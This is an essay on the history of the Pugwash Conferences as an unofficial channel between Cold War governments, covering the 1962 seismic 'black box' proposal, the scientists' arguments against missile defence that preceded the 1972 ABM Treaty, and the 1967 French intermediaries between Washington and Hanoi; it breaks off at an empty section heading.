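# The Pugwash Conferences as an unofficial channel between governments, and their use as a model for AI diplomacy

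## How Pugwash connected scientists and governments

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private international meetings where scientists, and more recently other specialists, discuss nuclear weapons and related dangers. The meetings and the organisation that runs them are named after Pugwash, the fishing village in Nova Scotia, Canada, where the first conference took place in July 1957. During the Cold War, the conferences gave American and Soviet scientists a regular place to talk while official disarmament negotiations kept stalling. Writers on AI governance now cite Pugwash as a model for talks between American and Chinese researchers.

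Scholars of diplomacy classify talks between states by who takes part. Track I diplomacy means official talks between governments. Track II means policy talks between people from rival states who hold no official negotiating role. Track 1.5 talks are unofficial, but some officials take part. A back channel is a private route by which messages or proposals reach a government outside its normal diplomatic service, and it doesn't require a meeting. For example, the American magazine editor Norman Cousins acted as an unofficial courier between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963. Kraft and Sachse (2020) cite this episode in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* to show how much unofficial contact mattered in those years.

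An unofficial channel can do at least three jobs. It can pass on arguments, as when a physicist hears a convincing case at a conference and repeats it to a minister at home. It can test proposals, so that both sides learn how people react to an idea before any government has committed itself. And it can carry messages from one leadership to another, in which case the courier's own opinions matter much less than getting the wording right. Joseph Rotblat, the Polish-born British physicist who ran Pugwash for most of its first sixteen years, was thinking of proposals when he described it, around 1967, as a channel where ideas "could be ventilated before they were taken up officially". Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, found the remark in his papers. A courier's message usually has a text and a date, as the 1967 contacts between Washington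 and Hanoi do, while an argument that an adviser heard over dinner leaves almost no record.

### From the manifesto to the first meeting

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, produced a far larger explosion than expected, and fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat in supposedly safe waters. The crew fell ill and one man died. People around the world began to worry about fallout, and scientists began to dispute official assurances that it was harmless.

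On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London signed by eleven people, most of them Nobel laureates, including Albert Einstein, who had died that April. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto warned that hydrogen bombs put the future of the human race in doubt, and it called on scientists to "assemble in conference". No Soviet scientist signed, though Russell had sent a draft to the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn. Fabian Lüscher's chapter in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), which draws on Soviet records, reports that Skobeltsyn sent a cautiously positive answer, which the Communist Party leadership had confirmed, and asked to meet and edit the text. That meeting never happened, but the exchange already looks like the next decade of Pugwash, when scientists wrote to one another and the Party read the Soviet replies.

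The first meeting took two more years to arrange. Russell worked with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, an open communist, and with three physicists in Britain, Eric Burhop, Cecil Powell and Rotblat. They planned to meet in India in January 1957 but abandoned the plan after the Suez crisis. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel and railway magnate, then offered his estate at Pugwash and paid for the meeting. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries attended. They aimed to influence governments, keep scientists in contact with each other and educate the public. In practice, access to governments came first. Kraft and Sachse describe the project as openly elitist, and it never tried to become a mass movement.

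### How the conferences worked

Pugwash had no formal membership. The Continuing Committee, a small steering group, invited scientists, often on a colleague's informal recommendation, and being invited one year did not guarantee an invitation the next. Anyone who had attended once was called a "Pugwashite". The American and British organisers tried to bring people from both the political left and the right, which made the meetings look neutral and brought in scientists with friends in government. Soviet scientists needed more than an invitation, because the Party controlled who could go.

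Pugwash was always short of money. Eaton paid for the first, second and fifth conferences, but he was also a friend of Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. The committee decided that his support was damaging Pugwash's reputation for neutrality and cut its ties with him, though American fundraisers still asked him for $10,000 in 1967. A private Austrian foundation paid most of the costs of the two conferences held in Austria in 1958 and 1959, and in the 1960s the host country's national science academy usually paid.

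The American group relied on small foundation grants and had $35,805 in hand in September 1962. Paul Rubinson, in his chapter of Kraft and Sachse's volume, writes that in 1960 representatives of the Ford Foundation asked the group to replace its leaders with more "reliable" people before they would finance the next conference. The group made no changes and still got the money. In 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had been secretly funding academic and student organisations. Bernard Feld, the MIT physicist who chaired the American group, assured colleagues that no such money had reached them. The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, another of its leaders, was less sure. He thought the group might once have received $3,500 from a fund that had served as a CIA conduit, though perhaps before the CIA began using it.

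The conferences ran under Chatham House rules, so participants could repeat what they had heard but not reveal who had said it. Each lasted three to five days. Delegates circulated papers in advance, the organisers kept small rooms free for impromptu meetings, and people could talk without an agenda at the many banquets, concerts and picnics. But each conference issued a public statement of its conclusions, and the committee sent the proceedings free of charge to heads of state. The statements later caused much of the trouble with Washington.

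Participants were also supposed to speak as individuals, in Rotblat's words "representing nobody but ourselves". In practice, delegates postured along national lines at every meeting, and Kraft and Sachse argue that the leaders knew this principle was never really followed. The historians call it a myth that the project needed, because it gave scientists a reason to come and to keep coming when relations were bad.

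Working groups became a routine part of the programme from 1961, and in 1964 Pugwash added longer-running study groups on subjects such as European security and biological weapons. The useful work seems to have happened in these groups. Steven Muller, a political scientist at Cornell University, told the American leaders in 1967 that the best exchanges came in working sessions with prepared papers, and advised them to confine the polemics to a single plenary. That is one observer's opinion, but it fits what an unofficial channel needs to pass on technical arguments.

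The Continuing Committee ran Pugwash, meeting two or three times a year to decide on venues, programmes and guests. It began in 1957 with five members: Russell, Powell, Rotblat, Rabinowitch and Skobeltsyn. A year later it had nine, three each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1962 the three nuclear powers each gave up a seat to make room for other countries. Rotblat, secretary general from 1959 to 1973, had the only permanent seat. The minutes give historians little detail, because members did much of their business by telephone or in private conversations on trains. The leaders were also wary of putting anything sensitive on paper, which made sense for a back channel.

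### How each side reported home

Soviet delegates reported back systematically. Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the delegation to the first conference and filed a full report with the Academy's governing presidium a month after his return. Later reports also went to the presidium, and Topchiev forwarded some material to the Party's Central Committee or to Khrushchev.

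What the American government heard about the conferences depended on which Americans had attended. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who sat on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee, attended the second conference in 1958 and immediately told the committee and the president that a nuclear test ban would not endanger American security. Feld routinely sent conference papers to the State Department. But Rabinowitch, who had done more than any other American to organise the early meetings, had no success when he went to see Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, in March 1960. Kistiakowsky told him, "I am not at all sure about the value of these ..."

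Western governments took a more favourable view of the meetings after the Moscow conference of late 1960. Advisers and strategists with government connections began to attend, among them Henry Kissinger and the British defence scientist Solly Zuckerman, which moved Pugwash some way from Track II towards Track 1.5. However, according to British records that Rubinson cites, the State Department sent no official representative, so that it could disown a bad result, though it discreetly briefed the American participants. In 1963 the Foreign Office asked whether Washington planned to plant official views at that year's conference in Dubrovnik. The British embassy replied that the Americans were relaxed about it and mostly hoped the scientists would stick to uncontroversial subjects.

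### Two very different delegations

The Party leadership controlled the Soviet delegates. For the first conference it approved four people, three of them scientists. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially Topchiev's translator and aide, but he was also monitoring the meeting for the KGB. Delegates travelled with written directives. Those for the second conference ran to twelve pages and included instructions to open with the launch of Sputnik and press for a ban on nuclear tests. Those for the third included instructions to get the conference to condemn American and British intervention in the Middle East.

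The Western scientists were free to criticise their governments, but their leading figures were political outsiders. Officials in London and Washington distrusted Rotblat and Rabinowitch, who had to rely on better-placed colleagues like Wiesner to get a hearing. On the Soviet side, Topchiev had been a Party member since 1932 and had served as a deputy minister. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". Scientists in a centralised dictatorship have little room to dissent but a short route to its leaders, while those in a democracy can dissent more freely but find it harder to reach the top.

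One proposal made at a Pugwash conference reached the Soviet leadership within months. At the 1958 conference in Lac Beauport, Quebec, the Hungarian-born American physicist Leo Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists should meet unofficially to discuss disarmament. With the support of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, Topchiev put the idea to Khrushchev in June. By 17 June the Party leadership had approved the meeting, though this was only permission to talk and not a change of policy. The meeting did not take place until 1960, after the Moscow conference. It grew into the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group (SADS), a smaller forum for the two countries alone.

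### The propaganda charge

In 1961 Thomas Dodd, a Democratic senator from Connecticut who chaired the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, published a staff report on Pugwash. Dodd denounced the conferences as "communist conclaves" and portrayed the American participants as dupes, outmatched by Soviet delegates who came to steer the meetings towards Soviet ends. His evidence was poor; Rubinson notes that he relied on friendly coverage of Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*.

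Complaints from the State Department were harder to ignore. In 1964 the committee's press release from the conference at Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, mentioned that one working group had unanimously opposed an American plan for a multilateral NATO force. Llewellyn Thompson, the department's senior Soviet specialist, wrote to Feld that the conference amounted to "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". Feld answered that access to some of the best scientists in Eastern Europe was worth giving Moscow a small propaganda advantage now and then. The physicist Alvin Weinberg told him not to be so dismissive. Weinberg recalled that the Russians had "relentlessly and skillfully" pushed their own wording at one conference, and said Pugwash was most useful when it could serve as "informal sounding boards for ideas which are not yet official policy". If the State Department lost interest, nobody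 on the American side would be listening to those ideas.

The Soviet archives largely support the critics' view of Moscow's intentions. In August 1957 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, urged the Party to exploit the growing scientists' movement against nuclear tests. The Central Committee ordered a press campaign around Pugwash, and within days the authorities had collected signatures from 198 scientists for a statement backing the latest Soviet test-ban proposal. When Topchiev asked permission in 1959 to hold a conference in Moscow, he called it "politically advantageous for us".

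Lüscher does not dispute this, but he argues that obedience and real cooperation went together. Soviet members had to persuade the Party that they had followed its line and persuade their Western colleagues that they had some influence in Moscow. They wrote differently for each audience, so neither the public statement from the 1960 Moscow conference nor the Soviet delegation's internal report can be taken at face value. The statement described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere", while the report described arguments with the Americans from the very start.

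His most telling example is a minor one from 1959, when Szilard sent Khrushchev a paper defending a "balance of terror" between nuclear powers. This contradicted the official Soviet demand for complete disarmament. Topchiev passed the paper to the Central Committee with a hostile summary, but advised against printing it in the Soviet press, because an editor would have to attack it and that would harm relations with Szilard, a fellow Pugwash participant. Topchiev thus brought an unwelcome American argument to the Soviet leadership while protecting the contact with Szilard. Nobody knows how often this kind of exchange happened, because almost no record survives of what Soviet delegates said informally.

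Party control also helped the channel work, because the scientists the Party trusted had someone to report to. A Soviet scientist without that trust would have spoken more freely if he had been allowed to travel, but he would have had nobody to report to. Kraft and Sachse think the Western Pugwash leaders understood this and regarded their Soviet colleagues' closeness to the Kremlin as both an asset and a risk. Party control also meant that a Western delegate could rarely tell whether a Soviet remark was a personal opinion, an instruction or a trial balloon.

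### The 1995 Nobel Peace Prize

In 1995 the Norwegian Nobel Committee divided the Peace Prize between Rotblat and Pugwash. The citation, which Kraft and colleagues reproduce, honours their long effort "to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics" and eventually to eliminate the weapons, but it names no agreement. Kraft and colleagues count the prize, along with tributes from Kissinger and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, among the signs that Pugwash mattered politically. The prize is reasonable evidence of Pugwash's reputation, but it does not show that Pugwash caused a particular treaty, such as the 1963 test ban or the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

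## How scientists' arguments reached the test ban and missile defence talks

Pugwash's influence is easier to check for the test ban than for the missile defence treaty, because Khrushchev and Kennedy mentioned Pugwash by name in their letters. By the summer of 1962, their main technical dispute was over underground tests. Each side could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space with its own instruments, but underground explosions could be mistaken for earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union suspected that they would spy.

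### The black boxes

At two Pugwash conferences in England in August and September 1962, scientists discussed a way round the problem. Each nuclear power would accept sealed, unmanned seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes", in its earthquake zones. American and Soviet participants endorsed the idea. The Federation of American Scientists explained in March 1963 that the recording equipment would be under some form of outside control, so the host country could not tamper with it. A station close to a tremor records a clearer signal, which lets experts identify more tremors as earthquakes and leaves fewer sites for inspectors to visit.

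The plan reached Khrushchev within three weeks. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), a private letter of 28 September, he credited it to two British scientists at the London conference, Edward Bullard and William Penney. He offered to accept two or three stations on Soviet territory, and said he had heard that "very prominent" American scientists approved of the plan. "So it appears that the scientists are already in agreement," he wrote, and he concluded that the governments could now move quickly.

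Kennedy discussed the letter the next day with Charles Bohlen and Llewellyn Thompson, both former ambassadors to Moscow. In Naftali and Zelikow's transcript, *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, Thompson thought the stations might add some assurance, especially if they sent their readings by radio, because everyone would notice if one went silent. Bohlen objected that some readings could still come from either an explosion or an earthquake. In his October *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy called the Pugwash suggestions interesting but said that his scientists wanted far more than two or three stations, and a modest number of inspections as well.

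By December the two leaders disagreed about whose proposal it was. Khrushchev described it as a British plan that the United States had accepted. In his reply of 28 December, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (published in January 1963), Kennedy said he had heard of it as a Soviet plan. He added that the Americans who signed the statement had spoken only for themselves and that none of them was a seismologist. A catalogue entry in the Russell Archives, *BRACERS Record Detail for 117635* (2014), describes a letter that Rotblat wrote to the *New York Times* that month, taking Russell's side against Kissinger in a public dispute over the scheme.

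The idea had reached Khrushchev, but he misjudged how much support it had. Soviet scientists rarely endorsed a proposal abroad without the Party's consent, so their approval was some evidence of official policy, whereas the signatures of prominent Americans were almost no evidence of Kennedy's policy.

Kennedy also objected on technical grounds to the three sites Khrushchev had named, which were all outside the areas with the most earthquakes. Stations there would help to detect tremors but would do less to identify them, and Kennedy wanted several around Kamchatka and Tashkent. On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the three. The black boxes were now part of official negotiations. The U.S. State Department's *January 1963*, a list of that month's documents, includes a conversation on 16 January between the American arms control director, William Foster, and two Soviet envoys, with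 Foster's comments on automatic stations attached.

### How many inspections?

The talks then stalled over how many inspections to allow each year. Khrushchev offered two or three, thinking he was meeting an American offer. He believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four might be enough. Kennedy answered that Dean had mentioned eight to ten, which was already a concession from the earlier American demand for twelve to twenty. In February Kuznetsov told the disarmament conference in Geneva that Dean had proposed three stations and three inspections. Dean flatly denied this in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963).

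This misunderstanding arose between two official negotiators, so it is hard to blame Pugwash for it, but it shows how little the scientists' agreement had settled. Better instruments might reduce the number of doubtful tremors, but the governments still had to decide how many they would accept.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests and therefore needed no black boxes. Kennedy and Khrushchev had already discussed such a ban in their letters of September and October 1962, although Khrushchev then wanted a five-year halt to underground tests alongside it.

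The *Pugwash Newsletter* (1976) later listed the partial test ban among the achievements the conferences had contributed to. The letters support the smaller claim that Pugwash's black-box proposal gave Khrushchev a form of monitoring he could offer to accept on Soviet soil, and kept the talks on a complete ban going for some months. The two governments then signed the partial ban, which they could agree on without this monitoring.

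### Why missile defences worried the scientists

The second argument, about strategic stability, took much longer to reach the talks. It is that missile defences can make war more likely, even though an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) only destroys other missiles, because defences speed up the arms race and give an advantage to whichever side strikes first in a crisis.

In an invented example, countries A and B each have 200 single-warhead missiles. A surprise attack by A would destroy 120 of B's missiles. B believes it can deter A as long as at least 50 of its warheads would get through in retaliation. A then builds 60 interceptors, each of which stops one warhead.

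| Situation | B's missiles | Left to fire | Stopped by A | Reach A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has no defence and strikes first | 200 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| A has 60 interceptors and strikes first | 200 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| A has 60 interceptors, B strikes first | 200 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| B builds 75 more missiles, A strikes first | 275 | 110 | 60 | 50 |

Before A built its defence, B could risk waiting out a crisis. Now only 20 of B's warheads get through if it waits, compared with 140 if it fires first, so B has a reason to fire first. B could solve this problem by building 75 more missiles, but A would see B's force grow by more than a third and might well respond. B could instead put two warheads on each missile, so that its 80 surviving missiles carry 160 warheads and 100 get through. This is cheaper than building new missiles, but to A it looks like preparation for a first strike.

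The argument against missile defence required both sides to accept that their cities would stay exposed to attack, which was a lot to ask of Soviet scientists who remembered the German invasion.

### From Udaipur to Moscow

American scientists developed the argument against missile defence at home. Two of its main advocates, Wiesner and his MIT colleague Jack Ruina, knew missile defence from government work and had advised Washington against it before taking their case to Soviet colleagues. They made the argument at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. Their most important listeners were the physicist Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a mechanical engineer who had become the leading Soviet figure in Pugwash after Topchiev's death.

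Artsimovich had already impressed the Americans in 1962. In his private notes, *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (1963), the strategist Donald Brennan described him as one of the few Soviet participants who engaged with a strategic problem on its merits. When Brennan sketched a remote lock that would stop a field commander from firing a nuclear weapon without permission, Artsimovich pointed out within a minute that the headquarters holding the combination would become a prime target. Artsimovich took the sketch with him, but Brennan could not tell whether anyone in Moscow ever looked at it. The same gap in the evidence recurs throughout the ABM story.

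Millionshchikov's view changed more slowly. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the fullest case for Pugwash's influence, describes him as deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Much of the evidence for this shift comes from two Americans who met him before and after it.

Many of the later conversations took place in SADS, the smaller Soviet-American forum, whose American half was a committee of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The Harvard chemist Paul Doty chaired the committee from 1963, when the Ford Foundation began to fund it, until 1975, according to the Academy's *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*. Contact thinned out for about three years during his tenure, and he spent much of 1967 trying to revive it.

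### Three days in December 1967

In October Doty (1967) wrote to the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that the Soviet side had invited Doty's group to Moscow to discuss missile defence, and that the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, had reportedly cleared the idea. He added that official talks would probably have to wait until after the 1968 US election, but scientists could start right away. Doty admitted he could not be sure how the channel connected to decision-makers in Moscow.

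Officials in Washington briefed the group on 5 December. According to one member's *Notes from Washington Meeting*, most of the officials thought the best result would be to bring the Soviet government to the formal talks that the United States had already proposed. They also suggested that the scientists could explain multiple warheads as a response to uncertainty about Soviet defences. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, did not want the group to deliver some American seismic data before it had gone through the official channel. He also preferred that they find an interpreter outside the embassy.

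Seven Americans met ten Soviet participants for unofficial (Track II) talks at the House of Scientists in Moscow on 28–30 December. The Americans included Kissinger, then a White House consultant. The Soviet side included the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa and Aleksandr Shchukin, a general who was deputy head of the commission overseeing the arms industry. Nine observers came and went at the back without speaking. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists among them a first deputy defence minister, a General Staff officer responsible for arms control and a KGB colonel.

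According to *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' confidential record, Doty began with the general argument that mutual deterrence was unpleasant but worked as long as each side could retaliate after an attack and neither could disarm the other. He said new technology now threatened that balance. Each side would assume the worst about the other's defences and warheads, build more to be safe, and end up less secure.

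Ruina said that the planned American ABM system was a thin one meant for China and would not work against the Soviet Union. But its opponents had found it hard to argue that the United States should hold back while the Soviet Union was building its own. He said Soviet defences had also encouraged the Americans to develop multiple warheads, and George Rathjens, a weapons analyst, said they had encouraged the development of the new Poseidon submarine missile. Part of what the Americans told the Soviet scientists therefore repeated the Washington briefing, and Doty said openly that his group's views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's.

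Wiesner returned to an older idea, the "minimum umbrella", a small nuclear force that each side would keep while it disarmed. The Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, had proposed something similar at the United Nations in 1962, and the *Pugwash Newsletter* (1964) said there was "little doubt" that Pugwash discussions had inspired him. Wiesner had in mind 100 to 200 rockets a side, at a time when the United States alone had about 2,200 missiles and bombers. At that level a government could badly miscount the other side's missiles and still be confident of deterring an attack. But with forces that small, a missile defence would be extremely unsettling, for the reason the invented example shows. Wiesner thought a defence would be safe only if offensive weapons were cut to zero.

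The Soviet group replied that defence could not be discussed separately from offence. Millionshchikov recalled that in 1964 he had heard Ruina call for a ban on missile defences. He said the Soviet group had not thought the idea worth analysing and could not have put it to the Soviet public after the destruction of the Second World War. He was very satisfied that the Americans were now willing to discuss offence and defence together. The historian Vladimir Khvostov chose the last of Wiesner's four written options, which was to limit both.

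By the end of 1967 the Soviet participants thought the Americans had come round to their view, which makes it hard to argue that the Americans simply converted the Russians. Shchukin still defended missile defence on moral grounds, and he and the engineer Anatoly Blagonravov denied that it was driving improvements in offensive weapons. When the Americans proposed keeping defences "thin", Shchukin answered that a defence too thin to affect the balance would be a cobweb. Millionshchikov may privately have moved closer to the American position, but he was unlikely to say so with generals and a KGB officer behind him.

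The meeting also produced little information. Rathjens asked what the Soviet build-up was for, whether a defensive line near Tallinn was meant to stop bombers or missiles, and why the Soviet Union wanted weapons that could fly on orbital paths. The record contains no real answer to any of them.

Discussion of Vietnam took up the whole second day and part of the third. Kapitsa called the war a great gulf between the two sides, and Millionshchikov said he could not imagine an arms agreement while the war went on. Doty pointed out that their governments were still negotiating a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

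The scientists finished with a list of about a dozen questions for further study. The first was whether the two countries could find acceptable limits on ABM defences. Millionshchikov thought it too early to take the questions to his government, because a Soviet leader would examine him "as if he were a student" and he did not yet have the answers. Ten years after the first conference, the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov complained that no Pugwash proposal had been put into effect.

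### The treaty and the case for influence

Official talks took nearly two more years to begin. According to the U.S. State Department, President Johnson pressed for an arms agreement while Soviet leaders tied it to Vietnam and the Middle East. In August 1968, just before the two governments were due to announce formal talks, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in November 1969, under President Nixon.

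Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow in May 1972, together with an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The treaty barred both countries from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could have two interceptor sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

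The treaty matched what the American scientists had been arguing for, and Evangelista thinks they helped to bring it about. The Soviet scientists they had persuaded knew the country's leaders, or knew people who did. Mstislav Keldysh, for instance, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, gave the visiting Americans lunch on the last day of the 1967 meeting, and later argued for deterrence at an important meeting on offensive forces. Earlier in 1967, at a Pugwash conference, a leading Soviet scientist had argued for limits on ABMs and a Soviet military official had argued against them, and Soviet leaders learned of the dispute. Soviet negotiators eventually used the stability argument themselves. But there is very little direct evidence of what any scientist told Brezhnev or Kosygin, and the negotiators may have adopted American language because it was useful with Americans.

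In 1992 the international relations scholar Emanuel Adler argued that a community of American strategists and scientists developed the theory of arms control, won over their own government and then spread their ideas to Moscow, with Pugwash as only one of several routes. This fits the 1967 record, in which the Americans arrive with a finished argument. The German political scientist Bernd Kubbig called his 1996 study of Pugwash and SADS *Communicators in the Cold War*. The December meeting suggests that "communicators" is about right, because the participants could explain and report but could not commit anyone.

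Soviet leaders could also have heard the argument directly from American officials, who had been making it to the Soviet government since January 1964. McNamara put it to Kosygin at the Glassboro summit in June 1967, and Kosygin rejected it. Evangelista's supporters can answer that Soviet scientists were more likely to believe colleagues they had known for years than a hostile government's defence secretary. That is plausible, but it explains the scientists' change of mind better than the leaders'.

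A stronger rival explanation is that Soviet ABM projects were going badly. If Brezhnev's advisers had told him that no useful defence was possible, he gave up almost nothing by signing the treaty. He also wanted an arms agreement to improve relations with Washington. Evangelista replies that some Soviet officials were still optimistic about the technology, and that wanting an agreement does not explain accepting this one. The first point matters more, but the surviving evidence doesn't show whether the leadership still listened to the optimists. If it did, the scientists' warnings may have been decisive; otherwise, the treaty would probably have come anyway. The two possibilities look about equally likely.

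Nothing suggests that the Pugwash conferences produced the idea or helped the governments exchange information about their forces. There is strong evidence that they built trust between scientists and changed some Soviet scientists' minds, though the 1967 record leaves doubt about how far. The evidence is weaker that those scientists would not have changed their minds without the conferences, that they took the argument to their leaders, and that this helped the two governments move towards terms both could accept.

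Three conditions seem to have mattered most. The Soviet participants had access to the leadership, in part because the Party controlled who attended. The leaders already had their own reasons to want a deal. And the scientists had come to trust one another through frequent contact, much of it outside the main conferences. Millionshchikov had rejected the argument when he first heard it, so a single meeting would not have been enough.

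All of this comes from one case, which historians study because the treaty was signed. It can show how an unofficial channel might work when conditions are good, but not how often such channels work. To estimate that, researchers would also have to count the meetings that produced no result, including those where participants had the same access and trusted each other just as much.

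## How two French scientists carried messages between Washington and Hanoi in 1967

From June to October 1967, two Frenchmen, Herbert Marcovich and Raymond Aubrac, carried messages between the United States and North Vietnam, which had no diplomatic relations. This Pugwash contact, which American officials code-named Pennsylvania, ended without an agreement. It is much better documented than the missile defence talks. The governments put most of their messages in writing, so historians can compare what one side offered with what the other took it to mean.

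### How the channel opened

In June 1967 Kissinger, a Harvard professor who also advised the State Department on Vietnam, attended a Pugwash meeting in Paris. He had already helped the department try to reach Hanoi through other go-betweens. Marcovich, a biologist, and Aubrac, an engineer, met him there and agreed to make a new attempt.

Aubrac had been a leader of the French Resistance. He had known Ho Chi Minh, the president of North Vietnam, since 1946, when Ho stayed with his family near Paris. Aubrac had refused earlier requests from other people to act as an intermediary. He explained why he accepted this time in a 2004 interview, excerpted in *Raymond Aubrac and Pugwash*, a 2012 obituary post on a Pugwash history site. The Pugwash meeting had impressed him, he said, and "any normal individual would have accepted".

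Kissinger reported the offer to the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, with a copy to McNamara. President Johnson called it "just another of those blind alleys that lead nowhere", according to the historian Robert Brigham in *A Lost Chance for Peace in Vietnam*. McNamara, who was losing faith in the bombing, persuaded Johnson to pursue it. Rusk doubted that diplomacy would move Hanoi to terms Washington could accept, as James Hershberg notes in *International Peace Initiatives* (2025).

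The Frenchmen reached Hanoi on 24 July. Their meeting with Ho was mostly ceremonial, and the real discussion was with the prime minister, Pham Van Dong. Dong told them that Vietnam had beaten the Mongols three times and that the US Army was less terrifying than Genghis Khan. But he also conceded that Washington didn't have to announce an end to the bombing. North Vietnam would talk after a "de facto" halt. The Pentagon Papers, the US Defense Department's secret history of the war, cover the contacts in a volume called *Settlement of the Conflict*.

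The two messengers then disagreed about what he had meant. Aubrac thought an invitation to negotiate could follow within days of a pause. Marcovich suspected that Hanoi might first want a formal assurance, though it could be secret.

Some officials in Washington did not much like the channel. *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume V, Vietnam 1967*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, includes a note of 9 August in which William Bundy, the assistant secretary for East Asia, called it "this rather tenuous channel". He said senior officials had just rejected the trade the Frenchmen had put to Dong, under which the bombing would stop if North Vietnam did not increase its reinforcement of the South. Bundy believed Aubrac was a communist and suggested giving messages only to Marcovich, although Aubrac was the one Ho knew.

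### Who had to move first

North Vietnam's foreign minister, Nguyen Duy Trinh, had said publicly in January 1967 that talks "could" begin only after the United States unconditionally stopped the bombing and all other acts of war against the North. Washington was willing to talk at any time while the bombing continued, or to stop bombing in return for some military restraint, but it would not stop bombing just to get talks.

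Both sides explained their positions to Norway, another intermediary. In June the State Department said that stopping the bombing without a private assurance would give North Vietnam a major military advantage, because Hanoi could keep the talks going for months while it moved men and supplies south. North Vietnam's ambassador in Beijing said that when his government had shown interest in negotiating before, the Americans had taken it for weakness and escalated.

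Kissinger gave the Frenchmen a new formula from Washington when he met them in Paris on 17 and 18 August. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on these meetings records that the two men objected to the word "if" because it made the offer sound too conditional. They proposed a phrase that Kissinger translated as "with the understanding that", and the State Department accepted it.

In the final message, the United States offered to stop the air and naval bombardment "with the understanding that this will lead promptly to productive discussions". It "would assume" that North Vietnam would not take advantage of the halt while the discussions went on. This was a concession, because Washington no longer asked Hanoi for a military step in advance. In a second paragraph, Washington warned that nobody could keep talks secret if the bombing suddenly stopped. If Hanoi wanted secrecy, the United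 States could instead reduce the bombing while the two sides talked.

American officials insisted that "no advantage" was an assumption and not a condition, but Hanoi had good reasons to doubt this. The message said that taking advantage would be inconsistent with progress towards a settlement, which sounded like a warning that the bombing would resume. It also did not define "advantage". The Pentagon Papers interpret the formula as allowing the war in the South to continue at roughly its existing level, but the message did not say this.

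North Vietnam also did not admit to having troops in the South, so it could hardly promise to restrain them. If it had made an official promise, Washington could have accused it of breaking it. American officials then kept asking whether Hanoi understood the assumption. According to *Settlement of the Conflict*, Hanoi apparently took these questions as a demand for a guarantee in advance. That seems a fair reading, because if the bombing would continue until Hanoi gave the right answer, the answer was a condition even if the message didn't call it one.

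### The August raids

While Kissinger prepared for Paris, Johnson's advisers were urging the president to bomb closer to Hanoi. On 5 August Clark Clifford and General Maxwell Taylor, just back from a tour of allied capitals, recommended shrinking the protected zones around Hanoi and Haiphong. On 8 August Bundy wrote that he could accept this, and he also drafted a message for Kissinger to take to Paris.

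Brigham writes that Johnson approved heavier bombing on 18 August, the day the State Department agreed to the Frenchmen's wording. Bad weather had delayed raids planned for earlier in the month. The weather cleared on 20 August, and four days of attacks followed. On the day Marcovich and Aubrac were due to leave for Hanoi, the US flew over 200 sorties, the heaviest day of bombing in the war so far.

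North Vietnam refused the two French scientists visas on 21 August. *Memorandum for the Record* (1967), written the next day by Chester Cooper, a State Department official, says that if they could not travel, they should give the message to North Vietnam's representative in Paris, Mai Van Bo. They did so on 25 August. Bo told them that Hanoi was too dangerous to visit because of the bombing. They replied that they had assurances on that point, valid until 4 September.

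The United States had suspended attacks near Hanoi for ten days from 24 August as a gesture of goodwill. But the pause came straight after the heaviest raids of the war and had an end date, so it looked more like a deadline. North Vietnam had also had a similar experience in December 1966, when Polish diplomats were close to arranging direct talks in Warsaw but the effort collapsed after American aircraft bombed Hanoi.

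Kissinger later told Bo that Washington had thought it unwise to change military decisions made before the Frenchmen reported on their July trip, except for attacks on Hanoi itself, because doing so would have revealed the secret contact to more people. This may explain why military planners carried on as usual, but not Johnson's decision on 18 August, since he knew about the channel. According to Brigham, Johnson later said that the United States should never have held back the bombing just because "two professors" were meeting.

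### Seven weeks of messages

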